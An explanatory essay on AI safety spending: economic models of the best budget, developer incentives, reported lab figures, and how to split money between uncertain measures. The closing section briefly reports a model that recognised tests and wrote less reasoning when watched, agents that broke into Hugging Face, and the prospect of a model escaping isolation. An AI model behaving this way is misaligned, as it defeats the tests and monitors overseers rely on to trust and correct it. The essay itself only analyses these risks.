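*W* is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline it is about 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or were only a fifth as effective, the product would drop to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

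Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of them.

### If the money may achieve nothing

The 8.1 per cent is an average over simulations, in each of which Jones finds the best budget for someone who knows all the figures, including whether spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which assumptions are true. Applying Jones's formulas to the expected benefit over the same ranges gives a best budget of about 11 per cent for that government. This is higher than the average because spending too little when spending works well does more harm than wasting some money when it doesn't.

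Suppose the baseline figures are right, except that there is an even chance that safety spending does nothing. Each dollar then reduces risk by half as much in expectation, which halves the right side of the first-order condition. Halving the original risk to 0.5 per cent has the same effect on the equation, and Jones calculates that the best budget in that case is 8.3 per cent of GDP. The government should therefore still spend about half as much as it would if it were sure of success. When the original risk is halved, 0.39 per cent remains after the spending, whereas the uncertain measures leave 0.78 per cent if they work and the full 1 per cent if they don't.

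In this model, the budget falls to zero only when the chance of success is below about 24 per cent. Under a reliability-based rule that required good evidence of a benefit, the government would spend nothing even if the chance of success were 50 per cent.

### Ten years of costs

Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with his own value of a life, because the recommended policy costs about four times what its benefits are worth. GDP per person is about 85,000 dollars, so spending 15.8 per cent of it each year for ten years comes to roughly 134,000 dollars. In return, each person's risk of dying falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth 33,000 dollars if a life is worth 10 million dollars.

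The reason appears to be that the model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. Using ten-year periods for both reduces the value of a life from 180 to 18, and the best budget at baseline becomes zero.

Some spending may still be justified, because the assumed baseline risk may be too low. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a risk of 5 per cent and consistent units, the best budget is again 8.3 per cent of GDP. But doubt about the remedy then matters much more. An even chance that the remedy will fail cuts the budget to about 0.6 per cent, because the benefit of the first dollar is barely above its cost.

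In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget of 100 billion dollars a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years it would cost about 3,000 dollars per American, so it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. It would fall short of that on the baseline assumptions, lowering the risk by about 0.01 points, but would lower it by about 0.055 points if the original risk were 5 per cent. Funding the most promising measures first might lower the risk by more than either figure, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk of extinction.

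### Objections to a single sum

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the boldness of Jones's model but questioned its structure. Jones averages over probabilities that nobody knows well. Lashkari suggests ambiguity aversion instead, which means judging each budget by its result under the worst of several plausible sets of probabilities, much as Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed.

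Ambiguity aversion could raise the safety budget if the government is unsure how large the risk is, but lower it if the government is unsure whether the remedy works. Suppose the government is unsure only about the risk, and thinks it could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 per cent. The worst case is 2 per cent, for which the best budget in Jones's original model is 23.2 per cent of GDP. If the government is instead unsure only about the remedy, and can't rule out that it is useless, then in the worst case the money does nothing and the best budget is zero.

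The government in Jones's model also decides only once. Lashkari, citing Acemoglu and Lensman's model, points out that a real government can learn over time. It could start with research and small trials, unless the danger might arrive before the results do.

Lashkari's most practical doubt is whether anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development. Jones takes the growth of AI as given and adds a safety budget. But many safety measures slow development, so their cost includes the delay to AI's benefits. For example, in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems. The work caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An accountant could record the engineers' wages as safety spending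 but would struggle to put a figure on the delays. The delays may also have reduced the risk, and Jones's formula would leave out both effects.

### What a developer would choose for itself

A company bears only part of the harm that its products could do, so the safety budget that is best for the company is smaller than the one that is best for society. Suppose a developer's model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 100 billion dollars, and every 100 million dollars spent on safety halves the remaining probability. The developer would bear a quarter of the cost of a disaster through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

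| Annual safety budget (million dollars) | Chance of a disaster (per cent) | Expected harm to everyone (million dollars) | Expected harm to the developer (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 500 | 125 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 250 | 63 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 125 | 31 |
| 500 | 0.0625 | 63 | 16 |

Society does best if the developer spends 400 million dollars, because the next 100 million would prevent only 62 million dollars of harm. The developer stops at 200 million because spending another 200 million would prevent 375 million dollars of expected harm but save the developer only 94 million. The possibility of bankruptcy widens the gap between these two spending levels, since a company can't lose more than it has.

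The company in the worked example faces a smaller version of this. If its users bear half of each incident's 5,000-dollar cost, the safeguard has to prevent 12 incidents instead of six for the company to break even. The test's estimate is also 12, so even a manager with a flat prior would expect no net gain for the company from adopting it.

Competition can also make safety more expensive for a firm than for society. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. Society loses much less than the firm, because the customers still get a similar product and the researchers still have jobs.

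Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. Such a tax would make developers pay something for the risk they create, and it would fund the research with money they don't control. But careful and careless developers would pay the same tax on their chips, so it wouldn't reward better safeguards.

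Firms have selfish reasons to spend on safety, since an unreliable model loses customers and a bad incident can bring regulation. These reasons are strongest for harms that customers notice and weakest for a rare catastrophe whose victims have never used the product.

### What developers spend

Few published figures show what developers spend on safety. Anthropic released one in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic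 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

One week is a small sample, and safety's share of computing power may differ from its share of spending. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were 8.95 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If safety had used 6 per cent of that, it would have cost about 540 million dollars. Safety's computing probably cost less, because much of the 8.95 billion paid for serving customers, but the estimate leaves out safety researchers' salaries. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in a draft of its share prospectus. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that the company called the returns on this spending unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for computing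 power, money and skilled researchers.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system, which looks for signs of unauthorised behaviour in its models, adds 20 per cent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* describes this as 20 per cent of AI companies' resources, although the article explains that it is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If the system monitored 30 per cent of a company's computing, for example, it would add 6 per cent to the total.

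Gifts to outsiders are easier to count. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent research in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of the company, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. But that sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes, and the foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

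Every figure for safety spending depends on what counts as safety. Anthropic described 6 to 12 per cent as safety work, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the same share "safety monitoring", which is a much narrower activity. A filter against weapons requests is plainly a safety measure. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably count the cost as either safety or commercial spending.

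Outside estimates don't solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides the spending of three AI companies into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of developers' publications, but companies publish selectively, and a title doesn't show what the work cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests of responsible AI are increasing but not keeping up with the technology, a finding that doesn't cover spending on the tests. Staff figures are no better. Mathur reported that Anthropic moved 100 people to safety work in November 2026, which shows a change of priorities but not how many people already did such work.

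In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 per cent, although Anthropic's figure is a share of computing power and its share of the budget could be higher. The expected-value rule does not justify any fixed fraction. In the table above, the best safety budget is 400 million dollars whether the developer spends one billion or ten billion on research. A fixed share has a practical advantage if it binds every competitor, because no developer can then gain by spending less. But it also gives developers a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety, so someone outside the companies would have to define the term and check the accounts.

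### Dividing a budget between two measures

Once a developer has decided how much to spend on safety, it has to choose between measures whose effects it understands to different degrees. Suppose it can spend its whole safety budget on either of two measures. Measure A, such as stricter access controls, will certainly remove 20 per cent of a risk. Measure B, such as a new training method, has an even chance of removing 50 per cent and otherwise does nothing. If the developer splits the budget, each measure's effect is proportional to its share of the money, and the effects add up.

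| Division of the budget | Risk removed if B works (per cent) | Risk removed if B fails (per cent) | Average (per cent) | Largest regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 per cent on A, 60 per cent on B | 38 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| All on B | 50 | 0 | 25 | 20 |

The expected-value rule favours B, and would do so as long as B's chance of working was above 40 per cent. Maximin favours A, because A provides more protection if B fails. If the developer can adopt only one measure, minimax regret favours B, because the most protection the developer could forgo is 20 points with B and 30 with A.

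If the developer can divide the money, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture, as it was when the company could install its safeguard in only some sessions. With a share *z* of the budget on B, the regret is 30 × (1 − *z*) if B works and 20 × *z* if it fails. The largest regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens when *z* is 60 per cent and both are 12 points. This mixture gives two points less protection on average than spending everything on B.

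Under the expected-value rule, a mixture is also best if returns diminish, which is likely when the first dollars go to the best projects. Suppose a measure's effect grows with the square root of its funding, so a quarter of the budget buys half of the full effect. The average is highest, at 32 per cent, when B gets about 61 per cent of the money. Under minimax regret, B gets less, about 46 per cent, but this lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

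### Overlap and shared failure

Two measures may stop some of the same incidents, which makes their combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the developer buys both A and B in full and B works. If they stop entirely different incidents, together they remove 70 per cent of the risk. If A stops a fifth of all incidents regardless of whether B would stop them, the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so together they remove 60 per cent. If B would stop everything that A stops, they remove only 50 per cent and A adds nothing.

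Overlap makes A less useful if B works but doesn't change A's value if B fails. The more the measures overlap, the more the developer gives up by spending on A if B works. The share of a fixed budget for B that minimises maximum regret therefore rises from 60 per cent with no overlap to 65 per cent when the measures act independently, and to 71 per cent when B covers everything that A does.

Overlapping safety measures can still be worth paying for, because if one fails, another may stop the same incident. OpenAI describes several layers of protection in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. As with the claims in a safety case, the overlap helps only if the measures don't fail for the same reason.

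Suppose the developer can afford two uncertain measures, B and C. Each has a 50% chance of halving the remaining risk and otherwise does nothing.

| How the measures fail | Chance that neither works (per cent) | Average share of the risk removed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One works exactly when the other fails | 0 | 50 |
| Independently | 25 | 44 |
| Always together | 50 | 38 |

Two safety measures that rely on the same assumptions are more likely to fail together, which also lowers the average amount of risk they remove. If each measure halves the risk when it works, the second halves only the risk left by the first, so the two together remove less than twice as much as one alone. A developer should therefore be willing to accept a somewhat weaker second measure if it relies on different assumptions.

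The cautious choice can even change from A to a mix of B and C, depending on how their failures are related. If exactly one of B and C will work, a developer that splits the original budget equally between them is certain to remove 25 per cent of the risk. Under maximin, that is better than A's certain 20 per cent, although B and C are each as likely to fail as to work.

AI safeguards often depend on the same assumptions. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises when people are checking on it could therefore weaken both behavioural tests and the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring also passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, and Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most security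 work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model has the same flaws as the model it watches, more copies will add little protection. Isolating a model from the internet, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the model's intentions, though a skilled enough model may find a way out.

Developers should also spend part of the budget on finding out which measures work. In the example with A and B, a developer who knew in advance whether B would work could choose the better measure and remove an average of 35 per cent of the risk instead of 25. Even if a conclusive test took a quarter of the budget, the rest would remove about 26 per cent. If B and C depend on the same assumption, testing it once would inform both decisions.
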